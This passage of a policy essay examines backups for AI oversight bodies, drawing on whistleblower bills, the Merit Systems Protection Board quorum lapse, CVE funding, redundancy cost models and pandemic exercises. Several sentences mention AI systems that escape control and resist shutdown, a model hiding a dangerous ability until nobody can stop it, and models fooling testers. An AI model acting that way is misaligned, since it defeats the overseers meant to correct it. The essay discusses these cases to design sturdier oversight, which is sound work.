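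A more serious weakness is that 180 days is a long time to go without a salary, and the lawsuit only starts then. The bill makes no exception for days when the government is closed, and it should stay that way. In the 2025 shutdown, the department stopped the clock for employers who wanted to contest safety citations. That was fair to them, but pausing the 180 days would make people wait longer to sue while the agency is closed and can't help them.

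Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, consider the bill the most robust protection yet drafted for AI employees, though they find significant gaps in it. They say its threshold is much lower than that of California's SB 53, which protects safety warnings only about risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

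The bill has made little progress on its own. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025, and it went to a committee where one of the 23 members is a cosponsor, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* still listed it in committee in July 2026. Its provisions have a better chance in the annual defence bill, to which Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed adding nearly identical text in June 2026. By mid-October, only the full House and a Senate committee had passed their versions of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*), so the whistleblower protections were still a proposal.

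Under the US Clean Air Act, a finding that a state has failed to plan adequately, rather than a fixed date, starts the handover to the federal government. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets a new limit on air pollution, each state has up to three years to submit a plan for meeting it. If the EPA finds that a state has submitted nothing, or rejects its plan as inadequate, the EPA must issue a federal plan within two years unless the state corrects the problem first. Citizens can sue the EPA if it misses that deadline.

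Unlike the whistleblower bill's trigger, this one can catch a bad plan as well as a late one. But whether a plan is "inadequate" is a judgement, so states challenge it in court. The EPA tightened its limit on ozone in 2015. Early in 2023 it rejected 21 states' plans for controlling pollution that drifts into other states, then issued a federal plan covering 23 states. The Supreme Court suspended enforcement of this backstop in June 2024, nearly nine years after the new limit, while lawsuits continued.

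Another limit of the Clean Air Act is that, while the federal government steps in for a failing state, no state can take over the EPA's job if the EPA stops doing it. In AI, federal neglect is the more pressing danger. Under conditional preemption, states would back up the federal government, because their laws would revive when a federal office stopped acting.

A handover trigger for the two testing agencies could combine a deadline with a substitute that is ready to start. If the Testing Office has not begun work on a model within a week of receiving notice of it, the Cyber Agency may demand the model and run the tests it already has. The substitute under the Clean Air Act is less ready, because it starts by writing a plan. The date of the notice and whether the Testing Office has begun work are both easy to prove.

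Dates can produce false alarms too. Suppose a healthy Testing Office is late with its monthly report one month in twenty, for innocent reasons such as illness. If a single late report activates the Agency, it will take over needlessly about once every 20 months. Requiring two late reports in a row would reduce this to about once every 35 years, but would delay the detection of a real failure by a month. The rules could still require the Office to explain the first late report within a few days.

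Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, proposes a way to agree on such arrangements before a crisis. A public authority would keep a registry of scenarios. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file an if-then plan for every scenario, stating the threshold at which they would act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The plans would then be compared to find gaps. An organisation that failed to act once its threshold was reached could forfeit a bond.

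Mengesha is writing about AI disasters, but the scenarios could include the closure of the Testing Office. If the Office was relying on the Cyber Agency to take over, and the Agency was relying on the Office to lend it biologists, the registry would reveal the problem in time to fix it. Mengesha also cites experiments in which people stopped contributing to a common defence once they were unsure where the danger threshold lay, which is a reason to use exact triggers rather than phrases like "serious deterioration".

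Mengesha suggests that being open about plans may substantially improve coordination even without legal commitment. That may hold for companies, which can usually do what they have planned, but it is doubtful for government agencies, because filing a plan does not give the Cyber Agency the power to demand a model. Mengesha also cautions that warning indicators turn into occasional check-ins when nobody pays to maintain them, and the registry would be at risk of the same neglect.

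### Five years without a quorum

Even an obvious failure can last for years if nobody is required to fix it. The US Merit Systems Protection Board hears appeals from federal employees who believe their agency wrongly dismissed or punished them, including for whistleblowing. The board has three seats and needs two members to decide a case, but a departure in January 2017 left it with only one, Mark Robbins.

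Robbins kept reading the files, writing an opinion on each case and storing it for a future colleague to vote on. No colleague had arrived when Robbins left at the end of February 2019. Robbins's votes then lost their effect, and the board had no members. It regained a quorum in March 2022, with about 3,800 cases waiting.

Everyone involved knew about the failure from the first day. To end it, the president had to nominate members and the Senate had to confirm them, and neither had a deadline. President Trump nominated several people during his first term, but the full Senate never voted on them.

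The board's administrative judges, who hear cases first, kept working throughout, and an employee who lost could skip the board and go to a federal appeals court. But if an agency lost and petitioned the board, the board could not rule, and the employee could wait years for back pay. In 2017 Congress let a lone board member extend the temporary orders that protect whistleblowers from dismissal while officials investigate, but this stopped working when the last member left.

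The new members took almost three years to clear nearly all the old cases. Then, in April 2025, the board lost its quorum again after Trump dismissed one member and another retired, just as mass dismissals of federal workers were producing thousands of new appeals. It regained a quorum that October. From the start of 2017 to the end of 2025, the board could decide cases for little more than a third of the time.

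A one-sentence rule could have prevented most of the damage: if the board lacks a quorum for 90 days, the judge's decision becomes final and either side can take it to court. The panel that settles disputes between the Testing Office and the Cyber Agency would need a similar rule. The government should also appoint alternates along with the panel's regular members, so that a single departure doesn't stop its work.

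### A catalogue that nearly lost its funding

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives every publicly known software flaw its own identifier. Without one, a software company and a hospital's security team might not realise they were discussing the same flaw. The database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology that fell behind in 2024 adds analysis to CVE's entries. MITRE, a nonprofit, runs the catalogue with money from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

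In a letter that became public on 15 April 2025, MITRE warned the programme's board that its funding would expire on 16 April. CISA extended the contract by eleven months overnight, and the catalogue kept running without interruption. CISA later attributed the scare to contract administration rather than a shortage of money.

CVE was rescued within hours, while the Merit Systems Protection Board took five years to restore, although both dangers were plain to see. CISA could sign the CVE extension alone, and thousands of security specialists were demanding that it do so. Restoring the board required a president and a Senate majority to agree, and most of the people it was failing were individual employees with little influence. When planning a recovery, it is therefore worth counting how many people have to agree to it.

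After a lapse, the supply of new CVE identifiers would have run down gradually, because more than 400 organisations, many of them software companies, can assign identifiers themselves from blocks they have already reserved. MITRE also said that the historical records would remain available on GitHub.

The scare sped up work on alternatives. Members of CVE's board announced a CVE Foundation, which would end the programme's reliance on one government for funding. The European Union's cybersecurity agency opened its own vulnerability database in May 2025, as EU law already required. Luxembourg's computer emergency centre launched the Global CVE Allocation System, in which participating organisations issue identifiers without getting blocks of numbers from a central office.

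The European database draws heavily on CVE's entries, so it would become less useful if CVE stopped. The foundation could take over the whole programme, but only if the people who now control it cooperated. Luxembourg's system can name new flaws without MITRE, but if half the world adopted its names and half kept CVE's, defenders would lose much of the benefit of a shared catalogue. Its designers reduced this problem by giving every existing CVE identifier a place in the new scheme.

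The imaginary country should keep a single register of upcoming models. Competition between testing agencies can reveal mistakes, but a second, competing register would mostly create confusion. Each testing agency should hold a current copy of it, and a second office should have the money and the legal right to add entries if the commerce ministry stops doing so.

### What a government can store in advance

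Legal authority is the most valuable thing to prepare, because it takes the longest to obtain in an emergency. A statute can give the Cyber Agency the power to demand models today but allow its use only after a trigger. Keeping this dormant power takes almost no resources. The statute should also specify when the power ends, or the Agency might hold on to it after the Testing Office has recovered.

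Money is harder to set aside. American law generally forbids agencies to spend funds that Congress has not provided, or to accept unpaid work outside emergencies, so testers could not volunteer during a shutdown. A reserve has to come from money that does not expire at the end of the year. The federal courts used fees and other such funds to keep paying their staff for more than two weeks of the 2025 shutdown. Three months' salaries for a small testing team would be a modest sum, though a legislature that wanted to punish the agency could also take the reserve.

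Staff-sharing agreements can settle in advance who pays for borrowed experts and who is liable for their mistakes. American states have one for disasters, the Emergency Management Assistance Compact, which also lets a nurse or engineer licensed in one state work temporarily in another. A version for AI governance would have to cover security clearances, because a biologist who waits four months for permission to read the files cannot help within a one-week limit. The two agencies should also avoid planning to borrow the same experts.

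Copies of data need more care because they can be stolen. The Cyber Agency mainly needs the Office's test results, methods and unfinished reports, and a contact at each developer who can quickly provide its unreleased models, rather than a copy of every model. The Office could deposit encrypted copies of this information every week, and an independent court officer could release the key when the trigger condition is met.

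Test software is the easiest thing to store, because a government can publish it. In May 2024 the British AI institute, which has no statute of its own, released its testing platform, Inspect, as open-source software. A test in Inspect has a set of tasks, a *solver* that gives them to the model and can provide tools, and a *scorer* that grades the results. Anyone may copy and change the code, so it would still be available if the institute closed. Another agency could start with working software instead of spending months writing its own.

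Inspect does not give a substitute institution the power to make a developer hand over a model or delay a release, and it does not set the score at which a model is too dangerous. The most sensitive tests, such as those for help with biological weapons, have to stay out of public collections, so the substitute needs a separate way to get them. Somebody also has to keep updating the software as models change. If every institute uses Inspect, a bug in a scorer becomes a shared cause of failure.

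How much time these preparations save depends on the slowest step. With Inspect installed and trained staff available, the Cyber Agency might run its first test a day after receiving a model. But if it has to wait six months for a law that lets it demand the model, having the software ready saves almost no time.

### Restoring the agency and learning from the gap

The Cyber Agency will not be able to do everything at first. Its plan should name the work it will drop, such as its own research, and the order in which it will test models. The plan should also cover what happens to a model that nobody can test in time. A developer should not have to wait indefinitely because a government office has closed, so the government could allow release to a small group of customers until a tester is free.

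While the Agency is doing the Office's work, someone else should decide whether to restore the Office, because the Agency might want to keep the larger budget that came with the work. Refilling the same posts makes sense after a hiring freeze, but if industry had captured the Office, it would probably restore the problem. In that case the country may do better to give the job to a new institution.

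The returning or new office should test a few models alongside the Agency before taking over. It will also have a backlog. The Merit Systems Protection Board owed an answer to every employee still waiting, but a testing agency can be more selective. It should start with the most capable models still in use and leave retired ones until later, unless people can still download their weights.

The last step is to record what happened, and someone other than the failed agency or its minister should do it. The US National Transportation Safety Board is a useful precedent because it investigates aviation crashes independently of the Federal Aviation Administration. It cannot order changes, but the Secretary of Transportation must formally respond to its recommendations within 90 days. A national audit office could investigate failures of AI oversight in the same way.

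Its report should record at least four dates: when the function stopped, when somebody noticed, when the substitute began work, and when normal service returned. The Merit Systems Protection Board's failure was noticed immediately but took five years to fix, so better monitoring would have made no difference. If an agency's tests became outdated, the failure might go unnoticed for a long time but be fixed quickly once found. After several failures, the government could also use the recorded dates to replace the invented figures of four years and one year in the availability formula.

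## Deciding how much redundancy to pay for

With estimates of how often overseers fail, a government can also calculate what a backup is worth. A backup is worth buying if it prevents more harm in an average year than it costs. Suppose that developers try to release one dangerous model a year, that the model does $1 billion of damage if the testers miss it, and that each testing body costs $20 million a year. One body misses 10% of dangerous models. If a tenth of its failures have a cause that affects every body and the rest are independent, two bodies both miss 1.8% of dangerous models and three all miss 1.1%.

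| Number of bodies | Expected loss a year | Saved by the newest body | Left after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | $900 million | $880 million |
| 2 | $18 million | $82 million | $62 million |
| 3 | $11 million | $7 million | −$13 million |

The government should stop at two. A fourth body would save less than $1 million a year.

Blanken and Lepore derive a similar rule for military units. If a task is worth *V*, each unit succeeds with probability *p*, and fielding a unit costs *C*, then a second independent unit pays when

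(1 − *p*) × *p* × *V* > *C*.

The term 1 − *p* is the chance that the first unit fails, and *p* is the chance that the second then succeeds. With *p* at 90% and *V* at $1 billion, the second unit is worth $90 million. Common causes of failure reduce that to $82 million in the example. If the two units never failed together, the second would be worth $100 million, the most that any backup could save here.

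The product (1 − *p*) × *p* is largest when *p* is one half, so duplicating very bad tests achieves little. If tests caught only 10% of dangerous models, a second body using equally weak tests would again be worth $90 million. Improving the first body's tests to catch half of all dangerous models would be worth $400 million.

### Which function to back up first

The saving of $82 million assumes that somebody acts on every warning, but testing is only one of the five steps in the chain described earlier, which runs from learning of a model to enforcing an order. If each step works 90% of the time and failures are independent, a backup for any one step is worth the same $59 million a year, so the cheapest backup should come first. Giving an existing agency a dormant power to order a halt, for example, costs almost nothing, while a second testing agency is unlikely to be the cheapest option.

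A step that is much weaker than the others should usually have priority. For example, if enforcement works only half the time, a backup for it is worth $164 million, while a backup for any other step is worth only $33 million.

Backups for different steps also make each other more valuable, because a warning is more useful when the later steps work. Once four of the five equally reliable steps have a backup, adding one to the fifth is worth $86 million. The value of adding more backups to the same step falls quickly by the third and fourth. A government should generally give every step one backup before adding a second to any of them.

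### Changing the assumptions

In the example, the second body pays for itself if a missed model does at least $244 million of damage, and the third does if the damage is at least $2.7 billion. If each miss does $1 billion of damage, the second body is worthwhile when a dangerous model appears at least once every four years or so.

False alarms reduce the gain. Suppose each body wrongly objects to 5% of safe models and either one can block a release. With eleven safe models a year, adding the second body blocks about one more safe model every two years. If each mistake costs $20 million, the second body is still well worth its cost. Each mistake would have to cost about $120 million to cancel the gain.

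Delaying every release can be more expensive. If the second body starts only when the first has finished, its testing might add a week to each of the year's twelve releases. At $5 million a week, the delays would cost $60 million and use up nearly all of the $62 million gain. Having both bodies test at the same time avoids most of this cost.

The estimates may also be wrong, but some errors matter much more than others. A government can be very unsure what share of failures have a common cause and still make the right choice. If the share were half instead of a tenth, the second body would still save $48 million, and it stops being worthwhile only when the share reaches about four-fifths. The third body saves at most $9 million, even if failures are completely independent.

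A small chance of a very large loss can change the decision. Suppose a missed model has a 99% chance of doing $500 million of damage and a 1% chance of doing $500 billion. The average loss is about $5.5 billion, and the third body saves $40 million a year, twice its cost. If the chance of the larger loss is one in ten thousand, the third body saves only $4 million. Nobody can measure such a probability well, so two officials who agree on everything else could reasonably disagree about the third body.

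### Preventing harm or recovering from it

Testing more models before release is one of several ways to reduce losses. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky distinguished *anticipation*, predicting and preventing dangers, from *resilience*, coping with harm after it appears and learning from it. Wildavsky thought resilience was usually the better strategy. By these definitions, a second testing body is a form of anticipation, even though it makes the oversight system itself more resilient.

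Wildavsky argues that people cannot predict most of the dangers of a new technology, so they will often spend money preventing the wrong ones. Wealth, knowledge and emergency services help against whatever happens. Preventing people from trying new things also stops them from learning and can leave older dangers in place. *Risks in the Modern World*, published by CEI, a think tank that favours free markets, describes Wildavsky's test for safety rules, which must save more people than they kill. By this test, an overseer that delays a medical AI has to count the patients the AI would have helped.

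Wildavsky kept this view after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979. *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter written days later, argues that accidents show that risk is part of life.

An obvious objection to relying on recovery is that some harm is irreversible. Trial and error works only if people survive the error and can stop repeating it. Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, so the disagreement is largely about which AI risks warrant prevention.

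| AI risk | More suitable strategy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A hiring tool that rejects qualified people | Recovery | The employer can stop using it and compensate them |
| A closed model that helps criminals hack | Mostly recovery | The developer can withdraw it, and victims can repair their systems |
| An attack that shuts down hospitals across a country | Disputed | Engineers can restore the computers, but patients may die first |
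| A gradual transfer of major decisions to AI | Disputed | Each step is reversible, but people may lose the ability to reverse them all |
| Publishing a model that can help make an epidemic weapon | Prevention | Nobody can recall every copy |
| An AI system that escapes control and can resist shutdown | Prevention | There may be no second attempt |

Someone who agrees with Wildavsky can object that almost any speculative danger might be irreversible, so a government that tried to prevent them all would never stop spending. Small failures are also informative. When AI agents broke into other organisations' computers in 2026, the damage was recoverable, and overseers learned about weaknesses that earlier tests had missed.

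But small failures are a useful warning only if they come before the large one and resemble it. A model that hid a dangerous ability until nobody could stop it would give no warning. This is a strong reason to put prevention first for the last two risks in the table, though it does not show how likely those risks are.

Staged release can make it possible to recover from some failures that would otherwise have to be prevented. If a developer runs a model on its own computers for six months before publishing the weights, it can still withdraw the model if mistakes come to light in that time. This doesn't help against an epidemic that starts in the first week.

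The two strategies also compete for the same money. If emergency teams could limit the damage from a missed model to $200 million, the second testing body would save only $16 million a year, which is less than it would cost. For recoverable harms, a government may therefore do better with one tester and backups for incident reporting and emergency response. For irreversible harms, it should pay for a second tester that uses different methods and a second body that can order a halt.

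Most governments will want some of each, as they do with natural disasters, where Lodge (2009) describes the choice as one between building defences and preparing for the aftermath. The British package in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) includes an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute, which tests models, and another £295 million for biosecurity and cyber defence. Much of the £295 million would be useful whichever model or attacker caused the harm, and Wildavsky preferred this kind of spending.

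### Too few people who can test frontier models

A budget of $20 million is somewhat low for a testing body. The think tank IFP estimated in 2026 that the American testing center, CAISI, would need $26 million a year for a limited version of its job and $84 million to carry out all its tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan. It had about $15 million, made up of $10 million from Congress and part of a loan from a government technology fund. The White House requested $27 million for 2027. Its science director, Michael Kratsios, told a House hearing in January that the center could benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop (2026).

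In the example, a limited second body at $26 million would pay for itself, but a full copy at $84 million would cost slightly more than the $82 million it saved. The full budget also covers work, such as international standards, that doesn't need to be duplicated to keep the tests running.

Britain's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. One of its 2026 job advertisements, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, calls it the world's largest and best-funded team working on the risks of advanced AI, which implies that the whole field is small.

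IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so $20 million pays for at most 57. A new agency of that size would need about half as many technical people as the British institute has, and some would probably come from the agency it was supposed to back up. If the loss of staff raised the first agency's miss rate to 15%, and the new agency also missed 15%, together they would miss 3.3%. The new agency would then save $67 million instead of $82 million.

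A country that cannot hire more testers could split its existing ones into two teams. If a tenth of failures share a cause, two half-sized teams do better than one full team that misses 10%, as long as each half misses less than about 29%. Half-sized teams may be able to achieve this for hacking tests, which a few people can run. Splitting is impossible for the hypothetical country whose eight weapons biologists are too few to form two teams.

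That country should keep the biologists together and look for a backup elsewhere, such as an ally's institute or university scientists who already have security clearances. IFP considers temporary staffing from partner agencies too piecemeal to support even a limited center. Temporary staff are more promising as a reserve for one function, provided someone checks that they would be free in an emergency.

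Two agencies could also share staff or tools, but this can make both fail for the same reason, which the second agency was meant to prevent. Suppose sharing saves $10 million a year but raises the proportion of failures with a common cause from a tenth to a half. The proportion of dangerous models that both agencies miss then rises from 1.8% to 5.25%, which costs an extra $34 million.

The danger is greatest when agencies share whatever decides the result, such as the test questions, the scoring or the one biologist who signs both reports. Secure computers and security vetting are safer to share, because people usually notice quickly when they stop working. IFP suggests that the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security could help CAISSI develop tests for weapons risks. This would be a good use of scarce experts, but it would make those departments less useful as independent critics of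 the tests.

### Overlap that nobody planned

Legislatures rarely choose backups by this kind of calculation. Doran argues that the US Congress creates overlapping programmes by accident because of its committee system. Several committees can write laws on the same subject, and each gains influence from having a programme to oversee. Procedural rules protect a committee's bill from changes by the rest of the chamber, which makes it hard to merge similar proposals.

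In Doran's example, four House committees each write a subsidy for college students. One creates general scholarships, one science scholarships, one agricultural scholarships and one a tax break, and a different agency runs each. By 2011, government auditors had counted more than a hundred federal programmes for surface transport and 47 for job training.

AI oversight could develop in the same way, with each committee building what suits its own area. The bill to put CAISSI into law went through the House Science Committee, and a committee that oversees the armed forces would have a similar reason to put AI testers in the Pentagon. The country might then end up with several groups testing for hacking and no backup for biological tests.

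Doran considers some overlap useful because committees with overlapping subjects develop different expertise, and their competition can improve the laws. Doran therefore suggests allowing redundancy in the design of programmes but limiting it in their implementation. Committees would keep writing rival proposals, but the full House would have more freedom to combine them. Members of rival committees could also sit on the conference committee that settles the final text.

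The proposal has drawbacks, as Doran acknowledges. Congress would learn less from comparing programmes in operation, and committee members might study a subject less if other members could easily rewrite their bills.

Doran also considers copying the commission that Congress used to close unneeded military bases. The commission wrote a single list, which took effect unless Congress rejected the whole list within 45 days. This kept members from protecting their local bases, but Doran doubts that Congress would give up so much control over many other subjects.

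Limiting redundancy to the design stage makes sense for setting AI standards. Two institutes can write competing drafts and the government can adopt one, since the existing standard stays in force if an institute closes. This approach makes less sense for testing, because if the testing body closes, an alternative that exists only on paper cannot test a model due out next week.

The costs are different too. Doran assumes that a programme is cheap to design and expensive to run, but IFP's estimate for CAISSI includes $24.6 million for developing tests and standards and only $13.7 million for running tests and monitoring the field, before computing and support costs. The choice should depend on which failure is more worrying. Having one agency run two sets of tests protects against a bad test, while having two agencies able to run the same set protects against the closure of an agency.

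### When military duplication is worthwhile

Blanken and Lepore describe conditions in which military duplication is the best use of a fixed budget, and several of these conditions apply to AI oversight. They also accept that much military duplication comes from lobbying and rivalry between the services. In the 1950s, for example, the Air Force and the Army developed nearly identical missiles, the Thor and the Jupiter.

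Duplication can help a government that cannot judge its experts' work. When the US Navy wanted a small nuclear warhead for its Polaris missile, scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory said nobody could build one. Edward Teller of the rival Livermore laboratory promised one within five years, and the Navy tested the missile from a submarine in 1962. This story relies on Teller's recollection, but the principle is sound. If a testing institute tells a minister that it cannot detect some kind of deception, the minister should be able to ask another institute.

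A unit may also need its own resources if others have failed to keep their promises. The US Marines have about twenty squadrons of attack aircraft because they believe the other services gave them too little air support in the Second World War and Korea. Similarly, an agency that has repeatedly waited for another to share models should get its own right of access to them.

The effort of arranging help also matters. Each US military service runs its own vehicles, which it needs every day, but they all get satellite images from one central office. AI agencies could likewise employ their own engineers for routine tests and share an expensive biological laboratory.

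Political leaders may also pay for redundancy to guard against disloyalty. In the early Soviet army, commissars countersigned officers' orders so that disloyal officers could not act alone. Blanken and Lepore take the political leader's goals as given and treat any departure from them as a fault. But AI oversight may also need protection from the leader, who has little reason to pay for it, so the money for that kind of backup has to come from a legislature, a state or another country.

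Blanken and Lepore also suggest a use for duplication that should not have been created. In 2005 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld announced a special operations command for the Marines, although expanding the Army's and Navy's existing units would have been cheaper. Now that the new command exists, Blanken and Lepore propose letting it compete with the older ones at fighting insurgencies, where commanders find it hard to measure success. Similarly, a government that discovers two AI agencies doing the same job could have both assess the same models for a year and see what each misses before closing one.

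## Testing whether an oversight system would hold up

If two agencies assess the same models for a year, the results show which one tests better, but not whether either could manage alone. Both stay open, so nobody has to notice a closure, use a dormant power or replace lost experts such as biologists. A country has resilience in its design if its laws name a backup and give it money and authority, but it has shown resilience under stress only if an institution has stopped working, in reality or in a convincing rehearsal, and its function has continued.

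A flawed design can look sound for years, as Japan's nuclear regulation did before the accident that INSAG-27 examined. A government can test its design by rating it against written criteria, rehearsing a failure or studying a real one. Ratings are easy to do and can cover every institution, but they mostly measure what institutions intend to do. Rehearsals and real failures show how institutions perform, but only in the specific failure that was staged or occurred.

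### Rating institutions against criteria

Rost's 2026 comparison of six arrangements is the most systematic rating of AI governance so far. It combines redundancy, graceful degradation and resistance to single points of failure into a single resilience grade. A "strong" arrangement has several redundant mechanisms, diverse institutions and demonstrated capacity under stress. An "adequate" one has redundancy and reasonable capacity, but that capacity is not fully tested. A "strained" one has capacity so limited or untested that the function is at risk, and a "failing" one has no redundancy.

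The table orders the arrangements by how far the AI's abilities exceed those of its overseers, from least to most. It includes the nuclear inspectors only as a possible model for AI.

| Arrangement | Resilience | Rost's main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Sentencing software in American courts | Adequate | States decide separately and use several tools, but nobody monitors them nationally |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules for AI medical devices | Strained | The workforce has shrunk by about 15%, and monitoring is weaker after approval than before |
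| EU AI Act | Adequate | Bodies at several levels could compensate for each other, but most are not yet operating |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspections | Adequate | They survived North Korea's withdrawal, but often find violations that nobody remedies |
| British AI Security Institute | Strained | It has no statute and no replacement, though its published software would survive |
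| Developers' voluntary commitments | Failing | Nobody outside takes over if a company's own safety governance fails |

None of the six arrangements earned "strong". The EU and the IAEA received the same grade on very different evidence. The IAEA has kept inspecting through decades of crises, while most of the EU's new bodies had not yet started work. Rost concedes that a more sceptical analyst could mark the EU down, because nobody can see redundancy work until an institution is under stress. That objection is right, and it is a reason to give every arrangement two grades, one for its design and one for its record.

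The British institute's grade looks generous. If nothing would replace the institute, it meets Rost's definition of failing, since even a strained arrangement is supposed to have some redundancy. Rost counts the institute's open-source testing software as a partial safeguard, but publishing software does not create a second institution that could take over the work.

Rost concludes more broadly that resilience seems to depend less on how capable the AI is than on how well people design institutions, because shutdown orders and good backups can work even when nobody understands the technical details. If so, governments can improve resilience now, before anyone solves the harder problem of understanding advanced AI.

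The ratings give this claim little support. In order of capability, the five AI cases are rated adequate, strained, adequate, strained and failing. If a second rater changed the EU's grade to strained, which Rost accepts would be reasonable, resilience would never improve as capability increased. By Rost's account, the FDA has the strongest institutional design in the sample, but it was still rated strained because it had lost staff.

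Rost acknowledges that one person devised the criteria and gave all the grades, and that six cases are too few for statistics. Because the most capable AI is also under the weakest institutions, the effects of capability and design cannot be separated, and Rost offers the pattern only as a hypothesis. A better test would compare different institutions that oversee the same models. If the European Commission kept its access to a model after the British institute lost its own, the model's capability could not explain the difference.

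The claim is still plausible for some kinds of failure. A repeal, a hiring freeze or a missing statute does the same damage whether the agency oversees sentencing software or a frontier model. The claim is less plausible for deception, because a model that can fool every tester will fool the backup too. Rost acknowledges elsewhere in the paper that having several levels of institutions stops helping when no level can verify the AI better than the others.

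### A preparedness index that met a pandemic

It is hard to know whether such ratings predict anything, because few AI overseers have faced a serious failure. Public health ratings had a better test, because COVID-19 began to spread within months of the Global Health Security Index's publication in October 2019. The index scored countries on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, and on their health systems, compliance with international norms and exposure to risk. It ranked the United States first of 195 countries and Britain second.

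The index was a poor predictor of early COVID-19 outcomes. *The Global Health Security Index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared scores with deaths per million in the first half of 2020 and found a correlation of only 0.31, which accounts for about a tenth of the differences between countries. The scores also failed to predict how soon countries would detect their first case. Countries at higher risk of importing the virus from China detected it sooner.

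The same study tested a second preparedness score, the Joint External Evaluation, which did about as badly. Yet the two scores were closely correlated (0.82). Rost's plan to add more raters could have the same problem. Agreement between raters would show that they read the criteria the same way, but they could all still be wrong about which institutions will hold up.

Most published studies concluded that the Global Health Security Index had failed, according to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*. Several found more deaths in the countries it rated as better prepared. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, showed that the result depended on the date. Among the larger European Union countries and Britain, higher scores correlated with higher death rates early in the pandemic (0.52), had no relationship with death rates by the end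 of 2020, and correlated with lower death rates by July 2021 (−0.55).

A likely explanation is that early deaths depended heavily on when the virus arrived, and it reached rich, well-connected countries with older populations first. Those countries also counted their dead more completely. By mid-2021 they had vaccines, and organised health systems could distribute them quickly. But Goldschmidt studied only a small group of similar countries, and anyone free to choose the date could use these figures to defend or condemn the index.

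Anyone who rates AI overseers should write down in advance what the rating is supposed to predict. For example, a rater could predict in January which of the EU's national authorities will answer a serious incident report within a week, then check in December. The rater should also separate what a country can do from what its leaders will choose to do. Excellent AI testers, like excellent laboratories, are of little use if a minister ignores their results.

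### Crimson Contagion

In the year the index ranked the United States first, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) rehearsed an influenza pandemic and found the country badly unprepared. The exercise, Crimson Contagion, grew in stages. A presentation by the City of Chicago (2019) lists a discussion among HHS staff in January, one for Chicago and Illinois in April, and a seminar for federal agencies and participating states in May. From 13 to 16 August, officials acted out the response with businesses and private organisations.

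HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Draft After-Action Report* (2019) describes an exercise in which tourists spread a new flu virus from China. The forecast was 110 million illnesses, 7.7 million hospital admissions and 586,000 deaths in the United States. The government did not have enough money to respond and had no quick way to redirect funds. Participants were unsure which federal agency was in charge. The twelve participating states struggled to request supplies because there was no standard process.

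Most of these problems remained when COVID-19 arrived. The administration had taken little action on many of the lessons, according to a New York Times investigation summarised by HuffPost. In March 2020 the government moved leadership of the response from HHS to the Federal Emergency Management Agency in the middle of the crisis, and states bid against each other for masks and ventilators.

Blaming all of this on neglect would be unfair. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) is dated January 2020, the month in which doctors confirmed the first American COVID-19 case. Its first two headings are legal authority and funding, and Congress would have struggled to change either within five months of the exercise. GAO's *Biodefense* (2021) also notes that federal departments had developed a range of joint plans for biological incidents.

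Crimson Contagion was much more useful than the index because it identified particular things that would go wrong. But it began 47 days into the outbreak, when everyone already knew about the virus, so it could not test how well the country would detect one. In February 2020 the government's own COVID-19 test kits were found to be faulty, and for several weeks most public laboratories could not test for the virus. An exercise for AI overseers should therefore start before anyone knows something is wrong.

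Someone other than the participants should write the report on a test, as with real failures. The National Academies found that the United States has no standard method for such reviews and that worries about legal liability discourage frank ones.

### Rehearsing the loss of an AI overseer

The imaginary country could run a month-long exercise simulating the loss of its Testing Office. The national audit office would run it, and only a few people would know the starting date. The Testing Office would then stop answering outsiders. Its staff would keep testing real models in private to protect the public, and the auditors would immediately pass on any danger the staff found. One developer would agree to submit a retired model in which engineers had planted two faults, one that helps with hacking and one that stands in for help with biological weapons.

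| Date | What happens | What the auditors record |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 March 2027 | The Office goes silent | When somebody outside it first writes down that it has stopped working |
| Tuesday 2 March | The developer gives notice of a model it will release on 31 March | When a substitute obtains the model and finds each fault |
| Thursday 11 March | An employee sends the Office an urgent warning | When somebody with power to act reads it |
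| Monday 15 March, 2 a.m. | AI agents appear in a simulated hospital network | When a team starts to cut them off |
| Wednesday 31 March | The release date arrives | Whether anybody has halted the model |

*Time to detection* runs from when the Office goes silent until someone outside it records the silence. *Time to takeover* starts at the same moment and ends when the substitute produces its first usable result, because a director can announce a takeover long before the staff can do the work. The auditors count a function as lost if it is missing for longer than its impact tolerance.

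This timetable shows a fault in the plan. The earlier trigger lets the Cyber Agency demand a model only after the Office has left it untouched for a week, but testing may be interrupted for at most a week, so the Agency has no time left when it starts. Shortening the trigger to two days would leave the Agency five days to work, and the government can make that change without disrupting anyone.

Suppose the exercise goes ahead. On 5 March a developer phones the Agency to ask why the Office missed an appointment. The Agency finds the hacking fault on 12 March and halts the release. Its duty team responds to the hospital within 40 minutes. Detection takes four days and takeover takes eleven. Nobody reads the employee's warning or finds the biological fault.

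The Agency stopped a dangerous model, but only because the model also had a hacking fault, and the Agency learned of the Office's silence from a chance phone call. A minister who looked only at the result would miss this reliance on luck. The record of lost functions shows that the country still needs a second inbox for warnings and a second team of biologists.

Large exercises are better for finding faults than for measuring reliability, because one success is weak evidence that a handover works. A handover that fails three times in ten will still pass a single exercise 70% of the time. Ruling out a failure rate of one in ten or higher, with 95% confidence, would take about 29 successful exercises in a row, and no country will close its Testing Office that many times.

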